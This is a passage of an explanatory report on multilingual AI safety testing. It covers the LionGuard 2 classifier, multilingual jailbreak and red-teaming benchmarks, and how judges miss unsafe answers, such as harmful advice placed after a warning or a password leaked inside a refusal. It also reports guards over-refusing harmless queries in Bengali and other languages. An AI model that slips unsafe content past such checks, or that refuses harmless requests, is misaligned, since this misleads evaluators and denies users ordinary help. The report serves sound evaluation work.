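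Training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for public English data alone and 81.5% for both. Different labelling rules cannot explain the gap between local and English data, because Gemini had relabelled the English data. The amount of data might explain part of it, since the final mixture had about six times as much local text as English text, but Tan and colleagues do not give the sizes of the two separate training sets.

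Translated training data made the classifier worse. On one Tamil test, F1 fell from 50.9% to 23.1% when Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations to the Singlish comments. They suspect that the translator, GPT-4o mini, lost the offensive meaning of many comments. They therefore trained the final version without translations, and it relies on the embedding model to place Chinese, Malay and Tamil texts near similar Singlish ones.

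LionGuard 2 uses embeddings from OpenAI and a 3.2-megabyte classifier with 0.85 million parameters. In an early trial, the classifier trained in 60 seconds on a CPU, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on an expensive GPU. The fine-tuned Llama Guard scored 4 points higher than LionGuard 2 on Singlish in one test and about the same in another. GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* reports that LionGuard 2 runs on AI Guardian, a platform for public-sector developers.

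### RabakBench

GovTech also built a test set, RabakBench, with 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Chua and colleagues used it to test 13 guards, and Tan and colleagues used it to test LionGuard 2. The table combines F1 scores from both studies. (The main comparison by Tan and colleagues appears to swap Chinese and Malay, which the table corrects.)

| F1 on RabakBench | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
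|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 78.4% | 66.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0% | 69.7% | 66.1% | 7.4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0% | 67.0% | 66.2% | 48.7% |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 54.6% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0% | 82.5% | 84.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 81.7% | 86.6% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Flagging everything | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

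Because 76.6% of the texts are harmful, a classifier that flagged every text would again get a high F1. LionGuard 2 scores barely higher than that in Singlish and Chinese, and lower in the other two languages.

The fairest comparison is with gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies a written policy. Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's categories as the policy, so both models used the same definitions. In Singlish, LionGuard 2 leads gpt-oss-safeguard by 6 points, compared with 24 points over OpenAI's older service. Averaged over the four languages, gpt-oss-safeguard (81.7%) and Qwen3Guard (82.3%) score slightly higher than LionGuard 2 (80.2%).

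The lead also varies by category. The next table gives F1 on the Singlish texts, using the milder level where a category has two.

| Category | LionGuard 2 | Best of five global guards | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 72.6% | 71.2% (Amazon) | 60.1% |
| Insults | 56.1% | 50.5% (OpenAI) | 68.0% |
| Sexual | 77.2% | 38.6% (Azure) | 63.8% |
| Violence | 40.0% | 57.7% (OpenAI) | 71.7% |
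| Self-harm | 58.9% | 61.4% (OpenAI) | 71.5% |
| Socially unacceptable conduct | 45.9% | 21.9% (Google) | 14.3% |

LionGuard 2 did best, by a wide margin, on mild sexual content and socially unacceptable conduct. GovTech's rules for these categories are unusual; for example, they count swearing about a long queue as misconduct. LionGuard 2 was behind on violence and self-harm, which most moderation services define in similar ways.

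### Why the test favours LionGuard 2

RabakBench and LionGuard 2 have the same four authors, and the same three language models labelled both the test and the training data. The test would count any mistakes they share as correct, as with Meta's reviewers. Chua and colleagues criticise other guards for flagging "jump down MRT track" as self-harm, because Singaporeans use the phrase, which refers to the local metro, to express frustration. Yet their own labelling instructions give a comment about failing exams that contains the same phrase as an example of self-harm.

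Some of the test texts are also harder for competing guards by design. One language model wrote Singlish texts to fool five guards, another suggested improvements, and GovTech kept texts that the guards misclassified. The five included the first LionGuard and services from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft, but not LionGuard 2.

*Toxicity Red-Teaming*, by Hu, Hee and colleagues, presents another Singaporean test and shares an author with the LionGuard 2 paper. LionGuard 2 scored 99.7% on the Singlish part of the test, but Tan and colleagues count all its tasks as hateful, so the test probably cannot show false positives.

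Better evidence comes from 391 Chinese, Malay and Tamil messages that native speakers wrote and labelled. The table shows the share each guard classified correctly.

| Accuracy | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 85.5% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 81.2% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Google Model Armor | 59.8% | 65.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.4% | 53.6% | 57.4% |
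| OpenAI Moderation | 53.8% | 39.8% | 36.1% |
| Flagging everything | 83.8% | 83.7% | 66.7% |

Most of these messages are harmful too, so flagging everything again does well. Tan and colleagues also report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for harmful and harmless messages, weighted by the number of each. Flagging everything would score about 76% in Chinese and Malay. LionGuard 2 scored 85.0% in Chinese and 81.4% in Malay, so it does tell harmful from harmless messages in both languages. It also beat every other guard tested in those languages. In Tamil it scored 41.1%, below the 53% for flagging everything.

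The classifier's weakness in Tamil is therefore real, though RabakBench may exaggerate it. Tamil speakers rated the benchmark's translations at only 2.49 out of 5, and a translation that loses the insult is still labelled "harmful", so the classifier can be marked wrong for passing harmless text.

### Outside Singapore

The first LionGuard did badly on general English tests. Its F1 was 35.0% on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot conversations, and 55.8% on OpenAI's moderation test. LionGuard 2, which has some general English in its training data, reached 73.7% and 70.5%. Amazon's guard scored 76.4% on BeaverTails, and Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2% on OpenAI's test, where LionGuard 2 beat only the first LionGuard.

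Tan and colleagues did not test LionGuard 2 on posts from Malaysia, whose colloquial English is similar to Singlish. A neighbouring country that adopted the classifier would also adopt Singapore's definitions of hate and misconduct.

### What another country would need

Computing power is the cheapest part of building such a classifier. A country also needs a large supply of informal local writing and the right to use it. Singapore's copyright law allows copying for computational analysis, and its forums are busy enough to provide millions of comments. A country where most online conversation happens in private chat groups would have trouble collecting even the 20,000 comments that LionGuard 2 used.

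It also needs language models that work well in the local language. Singlish is close enough to English that American models can label it with the help of a slang list. In a language they handle badly, both the labels and the embeddings would be poor. All the embedding models that Tan and colleagues tried did badly in Tamil, which tens of millions of people speak, so a language with far fewer speakers could be worse off. People could do the labelling instead. GovTech paid workers 0.20 Singapore dollars per text, so having people label each of the 138,000 original comments once would have cost 27,600 dollars.

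The country would also depend on a foreign supplier for embeddings. If OpenAI changes its embedding model, GovTech has to retrain and retest LionGuard 2. According to GovTech's *LionGuard* demo page, the newer LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's embeddings, so switching suppliers is possible. Doing without a supplier is harder, because the LionGuard 2 classifier scored only 51.9% on RabakBench's Singlish texts when it used BGE-M3, a free embedding model that a government could run itself.

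A poorer country might do better starting with an existing guard model. It could add a little local data, as in the experiments with American and Brazilian malware, or write a local policy for a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Either way, local people would need to label a test set that includes many harmless messages. At GovTech's rate, three labels for each of 1,000 messages would cost 600 Singapore dollars. Experts would then have to settle the messages that labelers disagreed on, which were almost half of the total in GovTech's case.

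## What a safety test in another language measures

When someone asks a chatbot for something harmful, a separate guard model can block the request, or the chatbot itself can refuse if it was trained to. Most multilingual safety tests measure the chatbot's refusals. Testers send it harmful prompts in several languages, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as safe or unsafe. The failure rate for each language is the share of answers in that language labeled unsafe.

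### Refusals and classifier accuracy

A chatbot's failure rate is a poor guide to how much harm a guard model would miss. A chatbot fails a safety test only when it writes something harmful, so one that cannot write a coherent sentence in Twi, a language of Ghana, will do well in Twi. A guard model that cannot read Twi still has to label every Twi message, and its labels will be close to guesses. Developers can also change a guard model's threshold for one language, but they have no such setting for a chatbot's refusals.

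Guard models can fail almost completely in a new language. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites results from the Singaporean test RabakBench. WildGuard's F1 was 78.9% in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil, while Amazon's guard scored 66.5% in Singlish and 0.06% in Chinese. Since most of the texts are harmful, the two guards must have let nearly everything through in those languages.

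A badly translated prompt is a bad test for either system, and both depend on how well the underlying language model handles the language. The judge is itself a safety classifier that reads answers instead of prompts, so it can also lose accuracy in a new language.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of failure. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They tested 16 mostly small or fast commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each at up to four levels of randomness. They ran all 3,150 prompts ten times on each of the 61 resulting configurations, which produced about 1.9 million answers.

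The analysis uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model is the pupil, the prompt is the question, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

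- θ, the model's general ability to answer safely
- δ, how much that ability changes in this language
- β, how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes all prompts, for all models
- τ, how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. In an invented example, a model has θ = 1.5 and the prompts have β = 0.5 and α = 2. In Swahili, δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.3.

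| | Ability (θ + δ) | Difficulty (β + γ + τ) | Difference × α | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| Swahili, τ = 0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 73% |
| Swahili, τ = 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | −1 | 27% |

An ordinary failure rate would show only that the model does worse in Swahili. The formula splits the loss into a part due to the model, a part due to the language and a remainder due to one prompt, which someone can then inspect.

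The data alone do not determine these values, because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ in that language by 1 would give exactly the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language and held their τ values close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small.

The estimates of γ and τ are less certain than the raw failure rates because they depend on the choice of anchors, which is a weak point. In a simulation where half the prompts were harder outside English, 60% of the chosen anchors came from that half, which is worse than picking at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, where some prompts were harder and others easier, the share was 27%.

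### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The same pattern appears in the raw failure rates, so it does not depend on the anchors. The other 39 were least safe in another language, often Swahili or Javanese for the GPT models.

Several configurations of one model are not independent evidence. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English, about the same proportion as with all configurations included. Grok had by far the largest differences. It might have seemed safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the prompts, so the researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, look for answers that showed a failure to understand.

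| Grok, all configurations | Unsafe answers | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe answers after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The audit found that incomprehension accounted for 4% of the Javanese answers, but it would have to account for about 31% to explain the whole difference between English and Javanese.

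However, the audit defined incomprehension narrowly. An answer qualified only if the model said it could not understand, replied in an unrelated language for that reason, or wrote something unconnected to the prompt. Any refusal of a harmful request counted as understanding. If Grok refuses unfamiliar-looking text more readily, it will seem safer in Bengali, although it may also refuse harmless Bengali questions.

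Checking this would require harmless prompts, and MultiJail was designed to have none. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, but refusing those still counted as safe. Mustafa and Wu describe this pattern in another test, LinguaSafe, where Claude was less likely to give harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English, but more likely to overreact to harmless prompts.

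Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on another set of prompts, XSafety, with 53 configurations. Again, 22 were least safe in English, but this group had lost eight Grok configurations and gained eight GPT ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the reversal is not peculiar to Grok or to MultiJail. It also means a model's least safe language can change with the set of prompts. The researchers do not know what causes the reversal.

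### Translation quality and the judge

Poor translation explains little of the prompt-specific gap τ. The correlation between translation quality and τ was about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ (the square of the correlation).

Severe mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 106, of which 40 were poor or unintelligible. Six of the 50 most extreme gaps involved these 40 translations, compared with two expected by chance. In Bengali, for example, "hot-wire" had become "warm", and "drugs" had become "medicine".

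Native speakers also looked at 30 prompts that had extreme gaps despite a perfect translation, and saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the American Social Security number. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

The automatic judge, GPT-5.2, scored answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. Two of the researchers rated 300 answers and agreed with the judge on 93% and 97% of them. They had help from native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and used Google Translate for the other languages.

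Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect) was 1.0 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, which the raters read in translation, but only 0.73 to 0.80 in the three languages rated by native speakers. The gap may be luck, since each language had only 30 answers and Javanese, also read in translation, had a κ of 0.74. But machine translation can also hide the details that a judge gets wrong, so the perfect scores are not very reassuring.

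Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5.2 with judges from Anthropic and Google on 9,450 answers. The three judges agreed most in Korean and least in Javanese and Bengali. Switching to the Anthropic judge raised GPT-4o mini's failure rate from 6.6% to 9.7%, and switching to the Google judge lowered DeepSeek's from 2.8% to 2.0%. Grok's reversal is probably too large to be caused by the choice of judge. DeepSeek gives unsafe answers so rarely that its worst language might well be different with another judge.

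### Large losses in African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses outside English in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, which studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They distrusted automatic judges in these languages, so they measured what happens inside the model. They tested open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than most commercial chatbots.

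Oppong and colleagues averaged the numbers that a model computes for harmful English prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference, r_en, as the model's English refusal signal. They calculated the same difference, r_L, in each African language and measured how much of the English signal it contained:

retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A share of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language shift the numbers in the English direction as strongly as harmful English prompts do. A share of 0% means no shift in that direction, and a negative share means a shift in the opposite direction.

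| Retained share | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

These figures are for literal translations. Native speakers also rewrote the prompts to fit local life, and the results were similar. Only Llama in Swahili kept more than a tenth of the signal.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the harmful ideas but do not connect them to refusal. In one case, Mistral complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, which fits that explanation. But the native speakers who read the outputs found models copying the prompt, switching languages, corrupting the Amharic script and inserting Bible verses into Twi answers. Models that do not understand the prompt would also show a weak signal. The researchers acknowledge that splitting words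 into fragments, which was especially severe in Amharic, probably distorts the measure.

As a check on behaviour, they calculated how likely the models were to produce a standard refusal phrase. The average probability was about 1%. Hausa had the highest, 3.6% for the literal translations, although its retained shares were among the lowest. Swahili had only 0.2%. The two measures rank the languages quite differently, so it is hard to treat the internal signal as a measure of safety.

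Tests that count actual refusals also show large drops. *LSR* (2026) found refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35% to 55% in four West African languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, interpreted the prompts correctly and rarely gave harmful answers in English, Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin.

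Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 studies and found only 18 that meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. They argue that speakers of these languages get answers that are less useful and more often harmful. They report that harmful answers rise from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese.

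That figure comes from tests of GPT-4 that Shen and colleagues published in 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models. Lucas and colleagues open their paper with an example of GPT-5 producing slurs in Javanese, but they cite the same 2024 work, which predates GPT-5.

Lucas and colleagues attribute the losses to the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during safety training. They report that these models do no better than chance in low-resource languages. Training with such scores could hardly teach a chatbot when to refuse in those languages.

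### How both results can be right

The tested models differ a great deal. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the Javanese prompts in the 2024 tests, while the newer, smaller GPT models that Zhang and colleagues tested had average failure rates of 4% to 7% across ten languages. The open models in the study by Oppong and colleagues had no explicit safety training in African languages.

The failure rate in English also matters, because a model that fails 1% of the time in English can be only slightly safer in another language. Grok's eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning failed 35% of the time in English, so their failure rate could fall much further in other languages.

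Studies also differ in which kinds of answers they count. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request, help with it, or give an answer that makes no sense. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful prompts in Yoruba, a chatbot refuses 40, gives harmful answers to 15 and nonsensical answers to 45.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of prompts it did not refuse | 60% |
| Share of all answers that are harmful | 15% |
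| Share of harmful answers, leaving out the confused ones | 15 of 55, or 27% |

*LSR* and the Yoruba study report refusal rates, as in the first row. Zhang and colleagues count harmful answers and leave out incoherent ones, as in the last row, though less than 1% of the answers in their tests were invalid. They and the Yoruba study both tested GPT-4o mini. The 46-point drop in its refusal rate in the Yoruba study is compatible with a much smaller rise in harmful answers.

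Even within one language, the choice of prompts can greatly change the result. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT failed on 53% of prompts from FLAMES, a Chinese test built around local values, but on only 1.6% and 3.1% of prompts from two simpler Chinese tests. The FLAMES prompts are also more adversarial, so cultural content may explain only part of the difference.

Present evidence does not show that chatbots always get less safe as the amount of text in a language falls. Small or older models do seem to risk becoming much less safe in languages they handle very poorly. There is too little evidence to say whether this is also true of current commercial models in languages such as Twi.

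### What 37 benchmarks cover

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 test safety and 10 test general language ability. They sorted the benchmarks by where the text comes from.

| Source of the text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Written by speakers of the language | 8 |
| Translated entirely from English | 2 |
| Generated entirely by software | 2 |
| A mixture | 25 |

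The small number of fully translated benchmarks understates how many rely on translation, because many of the mixed benchmarks also start from English. Mustafa and Wu give MultiJail a middle score for native data, for example, but describe its prompts in other languages as translations. They call translation from English the dominant method. A second rater who scored 12 of the benchmarks agreed only weakly with the first on this point (κ = 0.21), so the exact number that rely on translation is uncertain.

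Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks don't account for dialects or mixed languages. Only seven focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten benchmarks for general ability. Speakers of these languages have evidently been able to write test questions, but they have done so for few safety benchmarks.

Only five safety benchmarks systematically measure how often a system rejects something harmless. One of them, CSRT, tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the theory that attacks look unusual. The filter blocked 87% of harmless Bengali queries and 98% of harmless queries in mixed languages. A test with only harmful prompts would have missed these errors and given the filter an excellent score.

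Many benchmarks also use American or European categories of harm. IndoSafety, written for Indonesia, has seven categories of its own, including misinterpretation of Pancasila, the country's state philosophy. IndoSafety found that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese and Sundanese.

### The institutes' joint test in ten languages

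Government institutes ran a joint test that relied more on human judgement. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* announced it in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues published the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in 2026. The institutes mainly wanted to develop a common method, so they treat the results as indicative.

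The tests covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model break its instructions). Translators produced over 6,000 new versions, which native speakers checked.

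A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People then judged the same answers, and the reported results use their judgments, so a weak automatic judge could not distort the comparison between languages.

In the report, model A gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average, and model B did so 73.7% of the time. Most languages scored slightly below English, and none scored more than about 10 to 15% below it. Japanese and Mandarin also scored below English, so a large supply of text did not guarantee equal safety.

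The models did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about 50% of the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. English again did worse than other languages, but only on privacy, where its rate of acceptable answers was 8 points below the best language for model A and 14 points below for model B.

The automatic judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

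| Language | Automatic judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement wherever the institutes used them outside English. The Farsi and Cantonese tests included none, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others. The French figure is also hard to interpret, because the French chapter reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and more disagreement about what counts as a refusal.

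Agreement can also look high because most answers are safe. In Farsi, the human found roughly 27 unacceptable answers among 496. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the human on acceptability about 95% of the time while missing every unsafe answer. The actual judge overlooked unsafe details in Farsi, such as advice to send sensitive information over a messaging app.

The institutes based the results on a single run, and most languages had few annotators, so small differences between languages could come from how strict one annotator was.

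### Errors that the test can introduce

Mistranslation can make a model look more or less safe. If "drugs" is translated as "medicine", the model may answer a question that is now harmless. A judge who reads the translation should call the answer safe, but one who reads the English original may count it as a failure. A translator can also make the test easier by softening a prompt. SafetyBench reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered some of the rest.

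Raw machine translation can be very poor. LinguaSafe reports error rates of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay, which its correction process reduced to 12% and 3%. Even a correct translation may be too formal. The Farsi prompts in the institutes' test were formal, although people might well write to a chatbot informally.

A test that omits local harms makes a model look safer than it is, because the model is never tested on them. Imported prompts can make a model look less safe than it is when the request is acceptable locally, which is concept shift in the test itself. For example, one prompt in the institutes' test treated a use of T. S. Eliot's poetry as a copyright violation, but the Cantonese answers were judged by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016.

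**A judge that is weaker in one language** can make a chatbot look safer in that language than in another when it is actually less safe. As with the posts that Meta's classifier flagged, the share of answers that a judge labels unsafe depends on its error rates as well as on the true share. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's English answers and 15% of its Telugu answers are unsafe. The judge detects 95% of the unsafe answers in English but only 60% in Telugu, and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in both. It would then label 10.4% of the English answers and 9.9% of the Telugu answers unsafe, so the chatbot would look slightly safer in Telugu.

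The institutes saw several kinds of error by the judge. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In French, a model revealed a password in the same sentence in which it refused to reveal it, and the judge marked the password as safe. Farsi answers tended to explain first and refuse later, and the judge usually missed refusals that didn't come at the beginning.

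An evaluator's technical limits can also affect the refusal rate it reports. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators of refusals in ten African languages, and one found higher refusal rates than the other, perhaps partly because it could read longer texts without cutting them off. People agreed with over 87% of the labels from *AfriGuard*'s judge, but this is an average, so the judge could still do badly in one of the languages.

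The hardest error to see in the results is counting a model's incomprehension as safety. In the institutes' French test, a model agreed to decode a message on a subject it had instructions to avoid, but decoded it wrongly, and the answer passed. In a Cantonese test, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English, so the test partly measured how safely it writes English.

Suppose a chatbot understands 40% of harmful prompts in Twi and gives harmful answers to 20% of those. Its measured failure rate is 8%. If it understands every English prompt and gives harmful answers to 10%, Twi looks like the safer language. If the developer then improves the chatbot's Twi so that it understands 95% of the prompts, but it still gives harmful answers to 20% of those, the failure rate in Twi rises to 19%. The chatbot is now more useful to Twi speakers, but its failure rate in Twi is nearly twice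 the English rate.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* recommends reporting a model's refusal rate together with how often it understands the prompts. Asking harmless questions in the same language would help measure understanding. If the model answers them sensibly, its refusals of harmful prompts are much better evidence that it understood what it was refusing.

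## Testing a classifier before it is used in a new market

Health services that screen for tuberculosis already have a procedure for testing a classifier in each place before using it there. The classifier is software that gives a chest X-ray an abnormality score. People whose X-rays score above a threshold then have their sputum tested in a laboratory, which costs more but is much more accurate. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. But evaluations had shown large differences in accuracy between settings, even for the same product at the same threshold, so WHO considers it essential to set the threshold separately for each setting and population.

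Companies that sell antivirus or guard models could copy much of this procedure. The main obstacle is the number of labels they would need, because harmful items are usually much rarer than tuberculosis is among people with a bad cough.

### Five products in Dhaka

In *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) ran five commercial products on X-rays of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. No company had used these X-rays for training. Everyone also took a sputum test, whatever their X-ray showed, and 15.3% had tuberculosis.

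| Product | Approximate threshold for 90% detection | False positive rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| InferRead DR | 0.34 | 37.9% |
| CAD4TB | 0.50 | 27.1% |
| qXR | 0.60 | 25.7% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 0.60 | 32.8% |
| JF CXR-1 | 0.93 | 38.9% |

Each product has its own scoring scale. InferRead DR and JF CXR-1 both gave a person with tuberculosis a higher score than a person without it about 85% of the time. But at a threshold of 0.8, JF CXR-1 detected 93.0% of cases and InferRead DR only 35.4%. A clinic that switched from JF CXR-1 to InferRead DR and kept the threshold of 0.8 would miss about nine times as many cases.

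Only two of the five products, CAD4TB and qXR, met WHO's target for such a test, which is to detect at least 90% of tuberculosis cases with a false positive rate of at most 30%. All five did worse on people over 60 and on people who had had tuberculosis before. Results also differed between people who walked in and people who were referred. A threshold that works in one clinic may therefore be wrong for a door-to-door campaign in the same city.

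### The local procedure

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) is a toolkit for choosing a threshold. In its main design, a tuberculosis programme does the following:

1. It decides exactly where and on whom it will use the software. A city hospital, a health centre for miners and a rural village may each need their own study.
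2. It recruits everyone who is eligible, in the order they arrive.
3. It takes an X-ray of each person and records the software's score.
4. It tests everyone's sputum, including that of people with low scores.
5. It enters the scores and test results into an online tool, along with the size of the population, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the price of a sputum test. For every possible threshold, the tool calculates how many cases the programme would find and miss, and what the tests would cost.
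6. It picks a threshold.

The fourth step is expensive, but without it nobody would know how many cases the software misses. The Ugandan programme studied in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), for example, asked only people with scores above 0.1 for sputum, so the researchers had to estimate the software's accuracy under different assumptions.

WHO illustrates the last step with a fictional prison system. Its figures imply 100,000 prisoners, 3,000 of whom have tuberculosis. Each sputum test costs $20.

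| Threshold (out of 100) | Prisoners tested | Cases found | Cases missed | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 91,700 | 2,986 | 14 | $1,833,333 |
| 99 | about 3,100 | about 190 | about 2,810 | $62,585 |

At the lower threshold, the software misses almost nobody but refers 92% of the prisoners for a sputum test. It therefore saves very little of the $2 million that testing all of them without software would cost. A sensible threshold lies somewhere in between, and WHO leaves the choice to the programme. WHO points out that missed cases, unlike unnecessary tests, have no clear price. A company setting a guard model's threshold has the same trouble weighing a blocked homework question against an answered question about explosives.

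The size of the study depends on how precisely the programme wants to know the detection rate d. For a margin of error m and 95% confidence, it needs about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

people with tuberculosis. With a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 138 people if the detection rate is 90% and 384 if it is 50%. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of people to recruit.

| Prevalence of tuberculosis | People needed, 90% detection | People needed, 50% detection |
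|---|---|---|
| 20% | 690 | 1,920 |
| 2% | 6,900 | 19,200 |
| 0.5% | 27,600 | 76,800 |

In one of WHO's examples, two sites that can each run ten sputum tests a day need four months to test 1,600 people. At that rate, testing 27,600 people would take almost six years.

WHO therefore allows a cheaper design, in which the programme picks 276 to 768 people whose test results it already knows, half with tuberculosis and half without. However, the known cases often come from clinics, where people go once they feel ill, when the damage to their lungs is easier to see. A programme that screens apparently healthy villagers is looking for earlier disease, so a detection rate measured on clinic patients is likely to be too high. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias. A company would have the same problem if it tested a guard model on the most blatant harmful prompts it could find.

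### When the software or the X-ray machine changes

A threshold can go out of date even if the patients don't change. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of Lunit's software on the same 2,708 X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. Of the people X-rayed, 280 had tuberculosis.

| Version and threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | People sent for a sputum test |
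|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 54.2% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 76.9% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 56.8% | 1,633 |

The new version was slightly better at ranking people overall, but it gave higher scores to both healthy and sick people. With the old threshold, 570 more people would have been sent for a test and 17 more cases would have been found. With a new threshold, it performed about as well as the old version. Codlin and colleagues warn that developers give programmes little guidance on adjusting thresholds, so a programme might keep its old one and overwhelm its laboratory.

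CAD4TB's scores fell between versions 6 and 7. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis. To detect 90% of cases, version 6 needed a threshold of 52 out of 100 and version 7 needed a threshold of 21. About half of the people scored above 52 in version 6, but fewer than a quarter did in version 7. A clinic that updated the software and kept the threshold at 52 would therefore have referred far fewer people and missed many more cases. In Dhaka, version 7 had needed a threshold of about 50 for the same detection rate.

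Version 7 needed a threshold of 29 in South Africa and 19 in Lesotho, but this difference may be due to the X-ray machines or the people tested rather than the countries. The number of participants and the results for South Africa are identical to those for one of the five X-ray machines, so all the South African X-rays, and none of those from Lesotho, seem to have come from that machine. The South Africans were also patients with symptoms, whereas most people in Lesotho came from a household survey.

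Across the five machines, the threshold ranged from 7 to 39. Some of that variation is probably due to chance. The highest value comes from a machine with only 17 tuberculosis cases, where a 90% detection rate means missing one or two people, so a single unusual X-ray could change the threshold a lot.

### Matching the old referral rate

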